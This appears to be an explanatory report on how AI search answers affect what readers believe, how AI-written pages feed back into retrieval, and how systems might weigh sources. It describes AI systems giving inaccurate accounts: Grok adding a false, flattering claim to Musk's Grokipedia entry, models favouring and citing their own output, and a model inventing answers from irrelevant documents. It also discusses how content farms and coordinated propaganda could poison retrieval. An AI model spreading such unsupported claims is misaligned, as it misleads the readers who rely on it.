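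An answer's wording can also affect whether readers believe it. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues asked 404 people medical questions and gave some of them answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the answers began with phrases like "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less often and got more of the questions right, apparently because they relied less on the wrong answers. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that could have been due to chance.

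When an AI system rewrites a source, the hedges it drops are mostly impersonal, such as a radiologist's "may" or a newspaper's "reportedly". These might protect readers less than an explicit "I don't know" in the system's answer, so restoring every lost hedge could help less than it seems.

Steyvers and colleagues reported in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025 that longer explanations made people more confident in a language model's answers, even when the extra length didn't make the answers more accurate. People also overestimated the models' accuracy when they read the models' normal explanations.

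A list of search results can contain disagreement that a single answer hides. Aral and colleagues cite experiments in which people asked for and read a narrower range of views when they used a language model than when they used ordinary search. Opinionated answers also tended to reinforce what users already thought. In the searches that Aral's team collected, AI answers were less varied than ordinary results in every subject category.

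### How often people look at the sources

Readers rarely open the sources linked in a search summary, which limits their chance to discover a weak one. Lieb analyzed 68,879 Google searches that 900 American adults made in March 2025. People clicked a link inside the summary in 1% of visits to pages that had one. They clicked an ordinary result in 8% of visits to those pages, compared with 15% on pages without a summary. They also ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 16% for pages without one.

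These figures are correlations, and the searches that produced summaries differed from those that didn't. Google showed a summary for 60% of searches that began with a question word, but for only 8% of searches of one or two words. Someone who types "Netflix" probably wants to visit the site, whereas a person asking how long to boil an egg may need only a number. Another weakness is that Pew identified the summaries by rerunning the searches in April, by which time some results would have changed. Google objected that the study used "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset", according to PPC Land's *Google disputes Pew study showing AI Overviews reduce clicks by half*.

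*Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) describes the randomized experiment on Chrome users that PPC Land reported. For two weeks, a browser extension hid AI Overviews from 374 people and moved the other results up, while another 396 people used Google as normal. The extension also recorded when it hid an Overview, so the researchers could compare similar searches.

In the April 2026 draft, people clicked an average of 0.61 outside links per search when the extension hid the summary, and 0.38 when it was visible. In a later article, Agarwal and Sen give the revised reduction in these clicks as 39.8% and say the summaries led to a 34.5% increase in searches where people clicked no links. When Google had no summary to show, the two groups clicked at almost the same rate, which is strong evidence that the summaries caused the difference. Links inside the summaries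 received only about 8% of all clicks.

The summary's position seems to matter too. Summaries at the top of the page accounted for the whole reduction, while those lower down had no measurable effect. But Google chose the positions, so searches with summaries at the top may have differed in other ways from those with summaries lower down.

Over 95% of participants in both groups either noticed no change to their search pages or weren't sure. People without summaries were just as satisfied with their searches and found information just as easily. *AI Overviews in Academic Search* (Frommholz, 2026), a much smaller study of an academic search engine, also found no clear benefit. Its 30 users were slightly more satisfied and confident when summaries were available, but the differences could have been due to chance, and the users rarely opened the summaries.

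Clicks and satisfaction don't measure whether people believed something false. A reader who gets a correct boiling time loses nothing by not clicking. If the answer says that the Brisk 2 leaks, a reader who doesn't click misses the "no idea if true lol" in the source, but she may still be satisfied with her search.

People were less happy when researchers gave them only AI answers. Wang, Gleason and colleagues ran another randomized field experiment with 1,100 Google users, which Lazuk (2026) describes in *Examining New Research, "AI in Search Reduces Publisher Referrals"*. Removing Google's AI features raised the share of searches with a click to an outside site by 8.8 percentage points. Switching people to AI Mode lowered that share by 18.8 points and reduced their trust in the information they found on Google. The share of people using a rival search engine rose by 11.2 points.

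In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, many people assigned to AI Mode dropped out or installed another extension to escape it. This is some of the best evidence that users don't simply accept whatever an AI system tells them, but some of the participants' distrust may have been annoyance at losing the search page they were used to.

### Do people end up believing false things?

Readers can rate an answer as trustworthy without changing their minds, or absorb a claim from an answer they rate poorly. Evidence of harm therefore has to come from experiments that measure what people believe, remember or choose.

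Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people mock search pages about four debated health issues. Some pages had an AI summary emphasizing benefits, some had one emphasizing harms, and others had no summary. The researchers express the effect on attitudes as

d = (average with a summary − average without one) / standard deviation

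where the standard deviation measures how much people's attitudes vary. The benefit summaries produced a d of 0.25 and the harm summaries one of −0.27. If attitudes follow a bell curve, a d of 0.25 means that the average person who read a benefit summary was more favorable than about 60% of the people who read no summary.

Harm summaries also changed what people intended to do (d = −0.21) and which policies they supported (d = −0.23). For benefit summaries, these effects were under 0.1 and could have been chance. Benefit summaries changed attitudes more among people who knew less about the issue, but harm summaries did not show this pattern. If the benefit result holds more widely, it could make data voids worse, because readers often know little about the subjects with the fewest good pages.

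The experiment shows that a summary can change minds, but not that the summary was persuasive because an AI wrote it. People without a summary had less to read. A fairer comparison would have given them the same arguments in an ordinary article. The researchers also varied which side a summary took but not whether it was true, so some people may have changed their minds for good reasons.

An experiment on eyewitness memory compared accurate AI-generated summaries with misleading ones. Kohno (2026), in *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, reports that people watched a video of a car hitting a pedestrian, later read a summary of it, and then took a test of what they remembered. Misleading summaries lowered accuracy from 84% to 45%, according to Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026).

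In 1978, Loftus, Miller and Burns showed people slides of a car accident and then asked a question that mentioned a road sign. When the question named the right sign, 75% later picked the slide they had seen, compared with 41% when it named the wrong one. The drop is striking because these people had seen the accident for themselves, while someone who looks up a heater has no memory to check the answer against. Ordinary human questions produced this large an effect without AI, so AI's main contribution may be to supply more false details.

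In seven experiments with 10,462 participants in total, Melumad and Yun (2025) found that people who learned about a topic from AI summaries developed shallower knowledge than people who used web search, even when the core facts were the same (*Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search*). The topics included gardening, health and avoiding scams, according to Digital Watch's *Study finds AI summaries can flatten understanding compared with reading sources*.

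Adding links did not solve this problem. In an experiment with about 800 people, only around one in four clicked any of the links ChatGPT provided, according to *Chatbots may make learning feel easy* in Science News Explores. Melumad told PsyPost that once people had a summary, they weren't motivated to look further (*Learning via ChatGPT leads to shallower knowledge than using Google search*).

Participants also wrote advice based on what they had learned. Other people rated advice based on AI summaries as less informative, less trustworthy and less worth following than advice based on web search. Vagueness can therefore make the next reader cautious, at least until someone rewrites the advice to sound more confident.

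In the most direct test of whether trust leads to bad decisions, *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues asked people to research and compare products using either an AI search tool or a traditional search engine. People with the AI tool finished faster and enjoyed the task more. They chose about as accurately as the other group when the tool's information was reliable, but they relied on it too much and made worse decisions when it was wrong. Highlighting doubtful information helped them catch more of the errors, which suggests that many of them were willing to doubt the tool once they had a reason to.

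## What happens when AI-written text becomes a source for AI answers?

People publish what AI systems tell them, and other AI systems can then find it. Suppose the woman with the van starts a blog about fitting it out and asks a chatbot to draft a post about heaters. The feedback loop would run like this:

1. The chatbot searches the web, finds vanman_dave's rumour and writes, "The Brisk 2 can leak carbon monoxide at low settings." She publishes the post under her own name.
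2. A search engine indexes the post.
3. Someone else asks an AI system whether the Brisk 2 is safe. The post answers the question more directly than the old forum thread does, so the system retrieves it.
4. The system repeats the warning and cites her blog.
5. A reader of that answer publishes it too, and the next search finds two blogs that agree.

The first answer dropped "no idea if true lol", and the blog post leaves out the forum thread. Readers who click through from the second answer find a sensible article by a van owner, with no sign that an AI system supplied the sentence or that she never tested the heater. The warning is a supported claim at every step, and it seems to come from a better source each time, as bixonimania did after three researchers cited it in a medical journal.

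Retrieval can feed AI-written text back into AI answers without any new training. Model collapse is a related problem that arises during training. Shumailov and colleagues showed in *Nature* in 2024 that language models deteriorate when developers repeatedly train them on earlier models' output. *RAG Collapse* (Druck and Smith, 2026) explains the cause with a die. If someone rolls a fair die ten times, there is about a 73% chance that at least one number never comes up. A new die weighted to match those ten rolls could never produce the missing number, and the next ten rolls might lose another. Models lose rare words and ideas in a similar way, until their text no longer resembles the original data. But this result depends on each generation's text replacing what came before. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser and colleagues, 2024) found that the errors stop growing if developers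 keep the original data and add the new text to it.

### How many cited pages did AI write?

For *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about health, politics and the environment. The answers cited 26,266 different pages. The researchers extracted the text of 73% of these pages and ran it through Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. Pangram flagged about 16% of the pages it checked.

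Copilot had the highest rate, at 27.8% of its citations, followed by Gemini at 14.7%, Perplexity at 9.4% and ChatGPT at 7.3%. By topic, the rate was 16.3% for health, 13.3% for the environment and 11.1% for politics. The environment had the most pages but not the highest rate, although the paper names it as the worst topic.

The topic rates are rougher than the overall figure. The flagged pages across topics add up to 3,633, although Pangram flagged only 3,056. The researchers apparently counted a page again for each chatbot that cited it, which makes the rates too high. They also divided by all the cited pages, including those they couldn't read, which makes the rates too low.

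Pangram made no mistakes on a test set of 200 human texts and 200 AI texts. However, it classified as human 31% of 105 articles from seven websites that journalists had identified as AI-written. If it misses AI-written pages at that rate everywhere and never flags a human-written one, about 23% of the citations are to AI-written pages. But Allaham and Diakopoulos relied only on the sites' reputation, so people may have written some of those 105 articles.

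The detector, Pangram, also doesn't show how someone used AI. It flagged papers in PubMed Central, the US government's archive of medical research, but a scientist may have done the experiment herself and used a chatbot only to tidy her English. None of the 200 flagged pages that the researchers checked by hand disclosed any use of AI, so a reader could not distinguish such a paper from one written entirely by AI.

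About 97% of the flagged pages were on sites outside the 25 that the chatbots cited most. A blocklist of a few notorious content farms would therefore miss most of these pages. Factually, a site with 28 flagged pages, calls itself an "AI-powered research tool" and says on its homepage that "Accuracy is hard." A chatbot that cites it is relying on another AI system's interpretation of web sources.

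Druck and Smith found far more AI-written pages among ChatGPT's sources, 38.9% in January 2026 and 42.7% in June. Their questions probably explain much of the gap. Most asked for the best of something, such as restaurants or video games. For these, the June figure was 45.8%, compared with 27.5% for more general questions on topics such as personal branding. Companies have an obvious reason to mass-produce "best" lists. They also used a different detector, GPTZero, and counted pages it judged partly AI-written. Druck and Smith work for Graphite Growth, a marketing company with a tool that tracks chatbots' answers, so they have a commercial interest in the subject.

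### Accurate answers from fewer independent sources

In *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), of the South Korean search company Naver, tested what happens to search results as AI-written pages multiply. They took 1,000 questions with known answers from MS MARCO, a public collection of search questions, and used Google to gather ten web pages for each. To simulate a content farm, they had GPT-5-nano, a small, cheap model, write 20 articles per question, each combining several of the original pages and using the distinctive words that help a page rank. They added the articles one at a time, until AI had written 20 of the 30 pages for each question.

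The researchers compared two ways of choosing the ten best pages. BM25, a standard formula, scores pages higher if they contain the question's words, especially rare ones. The other method used a language model to rank the pages. When half the pages were AI-written, those pages took 68% of the top ten places under BM25 and 76% under the language model. By the end, they took about 80% under both. Random selection would have given them 67%, so most of the final figure reflects the number of AI-written pages, and the rest reflects the methods' tendency to rank them higher.

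In a second test, the model wrote clickbait without seeing the original pages and then replaced correct names and figures with plausible wrong ones. The table shows the final results of each test.

| Pages added | Ranked by | AI share of all pages | AI share of top ten | AI share of citations | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | BM25 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 68.2% |
| None | Language model | 0% | 0% | 0% | 68.4% |
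| Polished articles | BM25 | 67% | 81% | 87% | 67.7% |
| Polished articles | Language model | 67% | 80% | 82% | 70.2% |
| Falsified articles | BM25 | 67% | 19% | 0.5% | 65.6% |
| Falsified articles | Language model | 67% | 0.1% | 0% | 67.9% |

The polished articles hardly changed the accuracy of the answers because they were correct more often than the pages they came from. A stronger model checked every page against the known answer and judged 67% of the articles correct, compared with 52% of the originals. An article that merges four pages can pick up the right answer from any of them.

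An article that an AI writes from four pages can't contain evidence that those pages lacked. An AI system that reads ten such articles may learn little more than it would from two or three of the original pages, though it will find ten sources that agree. If most of the original pages share a mistake, most of the articles will probably share it too. The page that got it right may have dropped to fourteenth place in the search results, where the system never reads it. Accuracy averaged over 1,000 questions wouldn't reveal this, because most pages are right on most questions.

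Yu and colleagues infer the loss of diversity from the share of AI-written pages, but they didn't measure how much the pages differed from one another. Ten human rewrites of one press release would be just as repetitive as AI-written pages, so the original results may have been less diverse than they looked.

The language model's ranking kept the falsified articles out of the top results. Under BM25, their share of the top ten peaked at 24% and ended at 19%. Yu and colleagues call this a critical vulnerability, because ranking every page with a language model is expensive and many search systems rely on cheaper methods. Even so, 19% is far below the 67% expected by chance, and the model that wrote the answers rarely cited the false articles. Accuracy under BM25 still fell by two to three points, perhaps because false articles had displaced useful ones.

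These fakes were fairly crude, though. A propagandist could change a single fact in a polished article from the first test while keeping all the qualities that both rankers favoured. The experiment didn't include articles like that.

### When a model reads its own articles

Druck and Smith fed a model's answers back to it as sources. They gave the model at least five web pages and asked it the same question ten times. A language model picks its words partly at random, so the ten answers differed. They then had the model expand one answer into an online article, added the article to the sources, and asked the question ten more times. They repeated this for up to 30 rounds.

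One question was "Who are the best Twitch streamers currently?" Twitch is a site where people broadcast themselves playing video games. In the first round, all ten answers named Kai Cenat, half named xQc, and two named Squeezie. By the fifth round, every streamer appeared in either all ten answers or none. xQc was in all ten, and Ninja, whom the early answers had often mentioned, was in none. Nine separate runs of the same question ended with different lists, so chance largely determined which streamers remained.

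For questions like this one, a simulation counted as collapsed when all ten answers named the same people or things. For questions asking for general advice, it counted as collapsed when GPT-5.2 classified every sampled pair of answers as paraphrases. By these definitions, 1,216 of 1,528 simulations (79.6%) ended in collapse. About 8% had already met the definition in the first round, before the model received any of its own text as input.

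Druck and Smith added the articles in three ways. The table gives the share of questions that ended in collapse with GPT-5.2 Chat, the version that ChatGPT used at the time.

| How the articles entered | "Best of" questions | Advice questions |
|---|---|---|
| They replaced every source in each round | 88% | 91% |
| One replaced one source in each round | 88% | 95% |
| One joined a growing pool, which the system searched | 77% | 75% |

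The last design is the most realistic because the articles had to compete with the original pages for retrieval. Answers from Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also collapsed in most simulations, though the researchers tested these models only with the second design. Without the added articles, the answers did not converge.

When the researchers replaced just one source with an article the model had written, 23% of the "best of" questions collapsed, compared with 29% when they replaced all the sources. The model relied heavily on that one article. It cited its own articles 38.9% of the time, other AI-written pages 9.4% of the time and human-written pages 7.4% of the time.

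Druck and Smith found that the model favored its own articles even after they accounted for quality, which could have given those articles an advantage because the model wrote them to answer that exact question. They had GPT-5.2 score every source from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including accuracy, organization and how directly it answered. The model's own articles scored higher on most of these, although not on accuracy. Among sources with full marks for directness, organization and relevance, the model cited its own work 38.2% of the time and the original pages 13.3% of the time. When the researchers controlled for all eight scores, self-authorship raised a source's chance of citation by 26 percentage points, while authorship by another AI system made no difference.

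The study doesn't show why the model favours its own articles. It may favour their style, or conclusions it would have reached anyway. Giving it an article in its own style with a different answer would help to separate the two, but the study hasn't yet included that test. It also hasn't tested whether one company's model favours articles written by another company's model. If models don't favour each other's articles, collapse should be slower on a web where several companies' models write the articles.

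A collapsed answer isn't necessarily false, and there is no correct list of the best streamers. The loop can even remove a rumour. Names that appeared in only one or two of the first ten answers usually dropped out, and a claim that a few answers took from one odd page might too. The Brisk 2 warning is more likely to persist, because the forum thread is almost the only source. It would probably appear in nearly every answer from the start, and names that began that way dropped out only 7% to 10% of the time.

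### Grokipedia

In October 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by its language model, Grok. Musk offered it as an alternative to Wikipedia, which he considers biased to the left. Grokipedia opened with 885,279 articles (Fortune, 2025). Programmers told Grok to go through the million most popular Wikipedia articles and, in Musk's words, "add, modify, and delete" (quoted in Adair, 2026, *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*).

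Grok also chooses the citations (*Epistemic Substitution*, 2025), and readers can only suggest corrections. In *Fixing Grokipedia's Fake News* (Savage, 2026), a veteran Wikipedia editor who had submitted more than 100 suggestions explains that readers propose a change, cite sources and try to persuade the AI to accept it.

Tuquero (2025), writing for PolitiFact, found that Grokipedia often copied articles almost entirely from Wikipedia and that its sourcing was worse where the two differed. *What did Elon change?* (2025) compared nearly all of Grokipedia with Wikipedia and found that Grokipedia had about twice as many citations, but a smaller share led to reliable sources and a larger share to unreliable ones.

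The study also found encyclopedia articles that cited the Grok chatbot's own output, a pattern that a summary of the research calls "LLM auto-citogenesis". In these cases, Grok answers a question and then uses its answer as evidence for an article, so the feedback loop stays within one company.

Grokipedia also presents false claims from humans as fact. Renée DiResta, who studies online manipulation, found that her entry falsely accused her team at Stanford of censoring 22 million tweets during the 2020 election. In *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*, she gives this as an example of hallucination, but she also traces the claim to a partisan commentator, whose falsehood Grok had repeated in the voice of an encyclopedia.

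Bill Adair, the journalist who founded PolitiFact, counted 32 errors in his Grokipedia entry and thought Grok had invented only seven of them. A second entry credited him with 19 years in minor league baseball because Grok had merged him with a player of the same name who died in 2002. Both entries carried the label "fact-checked by Grok". Adair still thinks Wikipedia's editors could learn from Grokipedia, which is good at finding details on obscure websites.

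Other companies' chatbots soon began citing Grokipedia. *Wikipedia vs Grokipedia* (Law, 2026), a study for the marketing-software firm Ahrefs, counted 356,200 citations of Grokipedia in AI answers and 24.9 million of Wikipedia, a ratio of about 1 to 70. Most of the Grokipedia citations came from ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode. Wikipedia had an estimated 1,615 times as much search traffic, so relative to that traffic, AI systems cited Grokipedia about 23 times as often as Wikipedia. The marketing firm Profound estimated that Grokipedia received 0.01% to 0.02% of ChatGPT's daily citations in early 2026, according to Storyboard18.

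Since so much of Grokipedia comes from Wikipedia, many of these citations probably did no harm. But a chatbot that cites both encyclopedias for the same fact may be counting one source twice.

Grok also gradually took over the editing, and by about January 2026 it was making more changes than people were. On 31 January, the day after the US government released a batch of files about Jeffrey Epstein, Grok suggested adding to Musk's entry that the files had never mentioned him. The Columbia Journalism Review points out that they had mentioned him several times.

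Grokipedia then stopped reviewing suggested edits. DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone*, examined 34,519 articles with suggested edits. They found no decisions since about 24 April and 13,002 suggestions still waiting. In the first months after the launch, the typical wait had been about three minutes. SpaceX went public on 12 June, but its Grokipedia article still didn't mention this in August, although several readers had submitted the news. The researchers also compared archived copies of about 480 articles from before and after 24 April and found no change in the text of any.

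Updates resumed in late September, according to Adair. For the five months before that, a person with a false entry had nobody to persuade to correct it, while AI systems could keep citing it. Wikipedia has errors too, but any reader can usually correct one directly, and the page's history shows who changed what.

### How far the simulations describe the real web

Both simulations leave out new human writing. On the real web, people keep publishing pages about new streamers and new games, and these can break up a consensus among AI-written pages. The simulated systems also had no defence against AI-written pages beyond their ordinary ranking, whereas search companies adjust their rankings all the time. Druck and Smith acknowledge they haven't shown that collapse is already happening.

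Grokipedia's decline suggests that real systems can correct themselves. Search Engine Roundtable's *Grokipedia Seeing Decline In Google Search Visibility* reports that the site's visibility in Google began to fall in late January or early February 2026, and that ChatGPT, AI Mode and AI Overviews began recommending it less at the same time. The fall continued into the spring, and Search Engine Roundtable's *Grokipedia Continues To Drop in Search Visibility And AI Search Visibility* (2026) describes it as a familiar pattern in which sites that publish AI-written pages in bulk rise quickly, then drop as Google adjusts. But Grokipedia was huge and famous, while most of the AI-written pages that Allaham and Diakopoulos found were scattered across small sites that may never attract such attention.

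ChatGPT's choice of sources has also changed in ways that the simulations don't capture. *ChatGPT's Most-Cited Sites Tilt Toward Primary Sources, Data Shows* (Southern, 2026) reports that government health sites, research sites and regulators rose among ChatGPT's most-cited US sources in 2026, while explainer sites fell. It also reports that most free answers to logged-out users involved no search, which means those answers couldn't draw on newly published AI-written pages.

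The links that Xu and colleagues collected from real search summaries changed from day to day, so the summaries don't seem to have settled on fixed sources either. Their answers could still be converging, because different pages can all repeat the same answer.

### Is AI-written text less reliable?

Although a cheap model wrote the AI articles in the experiment by Yu and colleagues, they were correct more often than the human-written pages. The model had a big advantage, because Google had already found ten relevant pages for it to combine. On a subject where the web offers only one forum thread, the same model would have had only that thread to work from.

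The author of the text also matters less than where the facts came from. A chatbot that summarizes a laboratory's tests of the Brisk 2 will probably be more reliable than a van owner who copies a rumour. And a person can write an article whose content came from a chatbot. In Druck and Smith's example, a film writer asks ChatGPT for the best movies and writes up the list herself. Her article could narrow later AI answers just as an AI-written one would, and no AI-text detector would flag it.

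However, a language model can't run a heater for two winters and report that the alarm never went off. Unless someone gives it new observations or data, it can only rearrange what other people have published, so reliable answers depend on someone being willing to do the original work.

### Fewer clicks and less reporting

The same AI answers may weaken the businesses that pay for this work. In the randomized experiment on Chrome users, search summaries cut clicks to outside sites by about 40%, and most news sites earn at least some of their money from visitors.

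Suppose a consumer website spends $1,500 testing van heaters and earns two cents in advertising per visit. It makes $500 if search brings 100,000 visits but loses $300 if search brings only 60,000, in which case it doesn't test the next heater. An AI-written article based on the test costs a few cents to produce and can make a profit from a few dozen readers. These figures are invented, and a site with subscribers or regular readers would lose less, but the example shows why falling traffic could reduce original work much more than copying.

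Wikipedia faces a similar problem, although it doesn't sell advertisements. The LSE Impact Blog (2025) argues that AI tools "cannibalise" its content and its audience. Wikipedia's volunteers and donors come from its readers, so a smaller audience could eventually mean fewer people to correct its articles.

Citations in AI answers are an unreliable replacement for search traffic. Crowe (2026) reports in *ChatGPT citation drops look like unannounced Google core updates* that ChatGPT's citations of major publishers fell by as much as 90% in 2026, while the same publishers' Google rankings held steady. A publisher can't plan next year's reporting around traffic that might disappear without notice.

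Publishers can respond by blocking AI companies, as the BBC does. This protects their work, but it may make AI answers worse. Allaham and Diakopoulos cite research showing that reputable news sites are more likely than misinformation sites to block AI companies. An AI system that can't read the original report may instead read a version that another site rewrote with AI.

Experiments support the first half of this economic loop, the loss of clicks, but it is still largely an inference that this loss reduces original reporting. Newspapers were cutting reporters long before AI Overviews existed, so the effect of AI answers would be hard to separate from that decline. The most vulnerable work probably never had many readers, such as a safety test of one unpopular heater. On an obscure subject, a single test like that may be all that fills the data void.

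## How can AI systems be made to weigh sources better?

The simplest retrieval systems rank passages only by how well they match the question. A system that also weighs sources has to estimate how often each source is right and then decide which answer to accept when they disagree. Mathematicians solved an idealized version of this second step decades ago.

### One good source against three weaker ones

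Suppose three websites, each right 60% of the time, report that the Brisk 2 heater leaks carbon monoxide. A testing laboratory that is right 90% of the time reports that it doesn't. If every source counts equally, the claim that the heater leaks wins three to one.

Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, credit Nitzan and Paroush with proving in 1982 that a better rule exists for yes-or-no questions. If a source is right with probability p, its vote should have the weight

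w = ln(p / (1 − p))

Each website has a weight of ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41, so the three together have 1.22. The laboratory has a weight of ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20, which outweighs them. If the chance of a leak was 50% before any reports, the chance that the heater is sound is now about 73%. It would take six independent websites to outweigh the laboratory. A source that is right half the time has no weight, and one that is usually wrong has a negative weight, so its "yes" counts as evidence for "no".

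*Towards Group Learning* (2022) states that this rule requires each voter's chance of being right to be independent of the others'. If the three websites all copied vanman_dave's forum post, they count as one report with a weight of 0.41, and the chance that the heater is sound rises to 86%. The laboratory outweighs the three websites whether they are counted together or separately. But if six websites had copied the post and the system counted them separately, the rumor would win by 2.43 to 2.20, even though its proper weight would still be 0.41.

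The result also depends on the question having only two answers. Suppose the question is which of four fuses the heater needs, and a mistaken source is equally likely to name any of the three wrong ones. Independent sources will then seldom make the same mistake, so agreement is stronger evidence. With k possible answers, the weight becomes ln(p(k − 1) / (1 − p)). Three websites that are each right 60% of the time and agree on a fuse now have a combined weight of 4.51, compared with 3.30 for the laboratory, so the system should choose their answer. This argument also fails if the websites copy one another, because they would then repeat the same mistakes.

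### Estimating reliability by cross-checking

Nobody can look up the true value of p for a website. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, estimate it by comparing sources with one another, without human fact-checkers. Their method first works through a set of test questions:

1. For each question, the system retrieves the three best-matching documents from one source at a time. A language model answers from those documents alone, or replies "I don't know".
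2. A second model checks whether the documents support the answer. If they don't, the system changes the answer to "I don't know".
3. The system groups answers that mean the same thing, such as "11/2018" and "November 2018".
4. Every source starts with a weight of 1, and the sources vote on each question. "I don't know" doesn't count as a vote.
5. A source's estimated reliability, w, is the share of its answers that matched the winning ones.
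6. The system converts this into a new weight, v = N × w − 1, where N is the number of sources. It then repeats the vote and the estimate until the weights stop changing.

When a user asks a question, the system consults the sources in order of reliability until it has answers from four of them, then takes a weighted vote.

With nine sources, one that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 7.1, while one that is right 10% of the time gets −0.1 and barely affects the result. In this formula, N is the largest number of different answers the sources could give, which suits open questions better than yes-or-no ones. In the heater example, N = 4 would give each website 1.4 and the laboratory 2.6, so the leak would win by 4.2 to 2.6. Setting N to 2, the number of possible answers, would put the laboratory ahead again, by 0.8 to 0.6.

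In one test, the researchers built nine artificial sources, each with documents on about 60% of the questions. Good sources were right 90% of the time and bad ones 10%. The table shows the share of 1,400 general-knowledge questions that a small Llama 3 model answered correctly.

| Bad sources out of nine | All documents searched together | Equal votes | Weights from estimated reliability | Weights from true reliability |
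|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.2% | 74.0% | 73.7% | 74.5% |
| 4 | 45.8% | 63.4% | 69.6% | 69.9% |
| 5 | 40.9% | 55.7% | 67.2% | 67.0% |
| 7 | 29.4% | 32.7% | 55.8% | 55.8% |

With one bad source, giving each source a separate vote produced all of the improvement. Weighting the votes helped only when bad sources were common, and even with seven bad sources, the estimated weights worked as well as the true ones.

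Cross-checking picked out two honest sources among nine because each bad source chose at random from nine false answers, so the bad sources rarely agreed. But real propaganda is often coordinated. If seven sites from the Pravda network gave the same false answer, they would win the first vote. They would then earn high reliability scores while the two honest sources lost weight, so repeating the vote would strengthen the mistake.

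Data voids cause a related problem. When only one source addresses a question, its answer counts as correct because no other source contradicts it, so a hoaxer who writes only about invented subjects could get a perfect score. A local newspaper that is the first to get a story right, however, gets a lower score for disagreeing with everyone else. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that their method is hard to apply to specialized topics with few sources to compare. They also warn that a reliable account could suddenly become unreliable, for example after a hacker takes it over.

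The method is cheap enough to use with a large collection of sources. With 1,000 sources and GPT-4o mini, consulting every source cost 9.6 cents per question. Stopping after four answers cut the cost to less than a tenth of a cent and lowered accuracy only from 78% to 76.8%.

In a test on real claims, the researchers used Google News to check statements by two politicians and posts from a breaking-news account on X. They estimated that one politician was right 17.5% of the time, compared with 16.5% based on verdicts from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. For the other, they estimated 53.9%, compared with PolitiFact's 60.6%. Some of the news results probably repeated PolitiFact's own verdicts, which would have made the politicians' claims easier to judge. The method was correct on about 94% of those claims but only 79.5% of the X posts, because there was less coverage of recent events to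 check the posts against.

### Rating types of source, single claims and repetition

A developer can also assign the weights by hand. In *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026) multiplied each document's similarity to the question by a fixed score for its type of source. On a collection of 120 health documents, the share of suitable documents among the top five results rose from 48% to 72%. However, the collection was tiny, and labels identified the weak sources in advance. A partisan site that looks like a local newspaper would presumably be labeled a newspaper.

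A fixed credibility score for a source treats all its claims alike. *ReliableRAG* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) scores individual claims instead. A language model breaks each document into triples, each made up of a subject, a relation and an object. Another model rates each triple's credibility, and the system combines that rating with the triple's relevance to the question. It then builds its answer step by step from the triples that score best. The researchers report that, after they added false information to the documents, this method beat existing ones on three sets of questions that require several steps of reasoning.

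But converting a claim to a triple can make it look more credible by removing its caveats. The forum post about the heater would become something like (Brisk 2 heater; leaks; carbon monoxide), without "no idea if true lol". A model that rates the triple would have to rely largely on what it learned in training, which is no help with a rumor about an obscure heater. Hwang and colleagues make the same objection to an earlier method, because retrieval is meant to supply what the model doesn't know.

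Neither approach directly addresses repetition, which made all 13 models in the experiment by Schuster and colleagues side with a social media user over a government registry. Telling the models to ignore repetition helped only partly, so the researchers trained a copy of a small model, Gemma 3 4B, on 1,500 conflicts. When a table appeared twice, the copy had to give the same probabilities that the original gave when the table appeared once.

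Combined with an instruction to consider credibility, this training cut the effect of repeating the social media user's table from 33 percentage points to 7. The training examples had used only newspapers and private individuals, so the improvement extended to kinds of source that weren't in the training. The researchers tested one small model on multiple-choice questions, and they don't know whether the method would work on ordinary web pages, where copies are rarely identical.

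### Why good sources aren't enough

All these methods influence which pages a model reads or follows. When the model writes its answer, it can still add claims that a good page doesn't make or leave out the page's qualifications. The audits of AI Overviews found answers that cited respectable sites for claims those sites didn't contain.

Hwang and colleagues gave a model documents irrelevant to the question and told it to reply "I don't know" in such cases. It did so only 51% of the time. In another 26% of cases it gave the correct answer, evidently from its training, and in 23% it made something up. Making the documents more reliable wouldn't have helped, because they didn't address the question.

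Checking each answer against the documents raised the share of "I don't know" replies to 91%, but it also removed most of the correct answers that the model had given from memory. When the documents contained a falsehood, the same check reduced false answers only from 76% to 71%, because the documents supported them. A system therefore needs to check whether its sources are credible, as well as whether they support its answers.

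### Declining to answer

If neither check gives a clear result, the system can decline to answer. Google and Microsoft do this when they withhold search summaries, and Copilot did it with the altered photograph of the White House dinner.

Declining to answer prevents some false answers but also withholds useful ones, as NewsGuard's audits showed when chatbots stopped declining. Whether a system should decline depends on the stakes. If a wrong answer does c times as much harm as a right one does good, the system should answer only when its probability of being right exceeds c / (1 + c). For c = 4, the threshold is 80%, so a 73% probability that the laboratory is right and the three independent websites are wrong wouldn't be enough. The system could still describe the disagreement and recommend an alarm, which would help someone who plans to sleep beside the heater more than no answer would.

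A rule like this works only if the model can tell when its evidence is inadequate. In the test by Schuster and colleagues where "Can't be answered" was the correct choice, telling the models who had supplied each table made little difference to most of them. But Qwen 2.5 32B became more likely to guess, and the average probability it gave to the correct choice fell from 59% to 46%.

### Naming sources and marking disputes

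An answer can also repeat a doubtful claim and name its source. In NPR's test, ChatGPT warned that figures for a Taiwanese petition seemed to come from Chinese state media. The evidence that this helps readers is mostly indirect, but Hovland and Weiss's experiment suggests that writing "according to an anonymous forum user" in the sentence would help more than identifying the source only in a link few people open.

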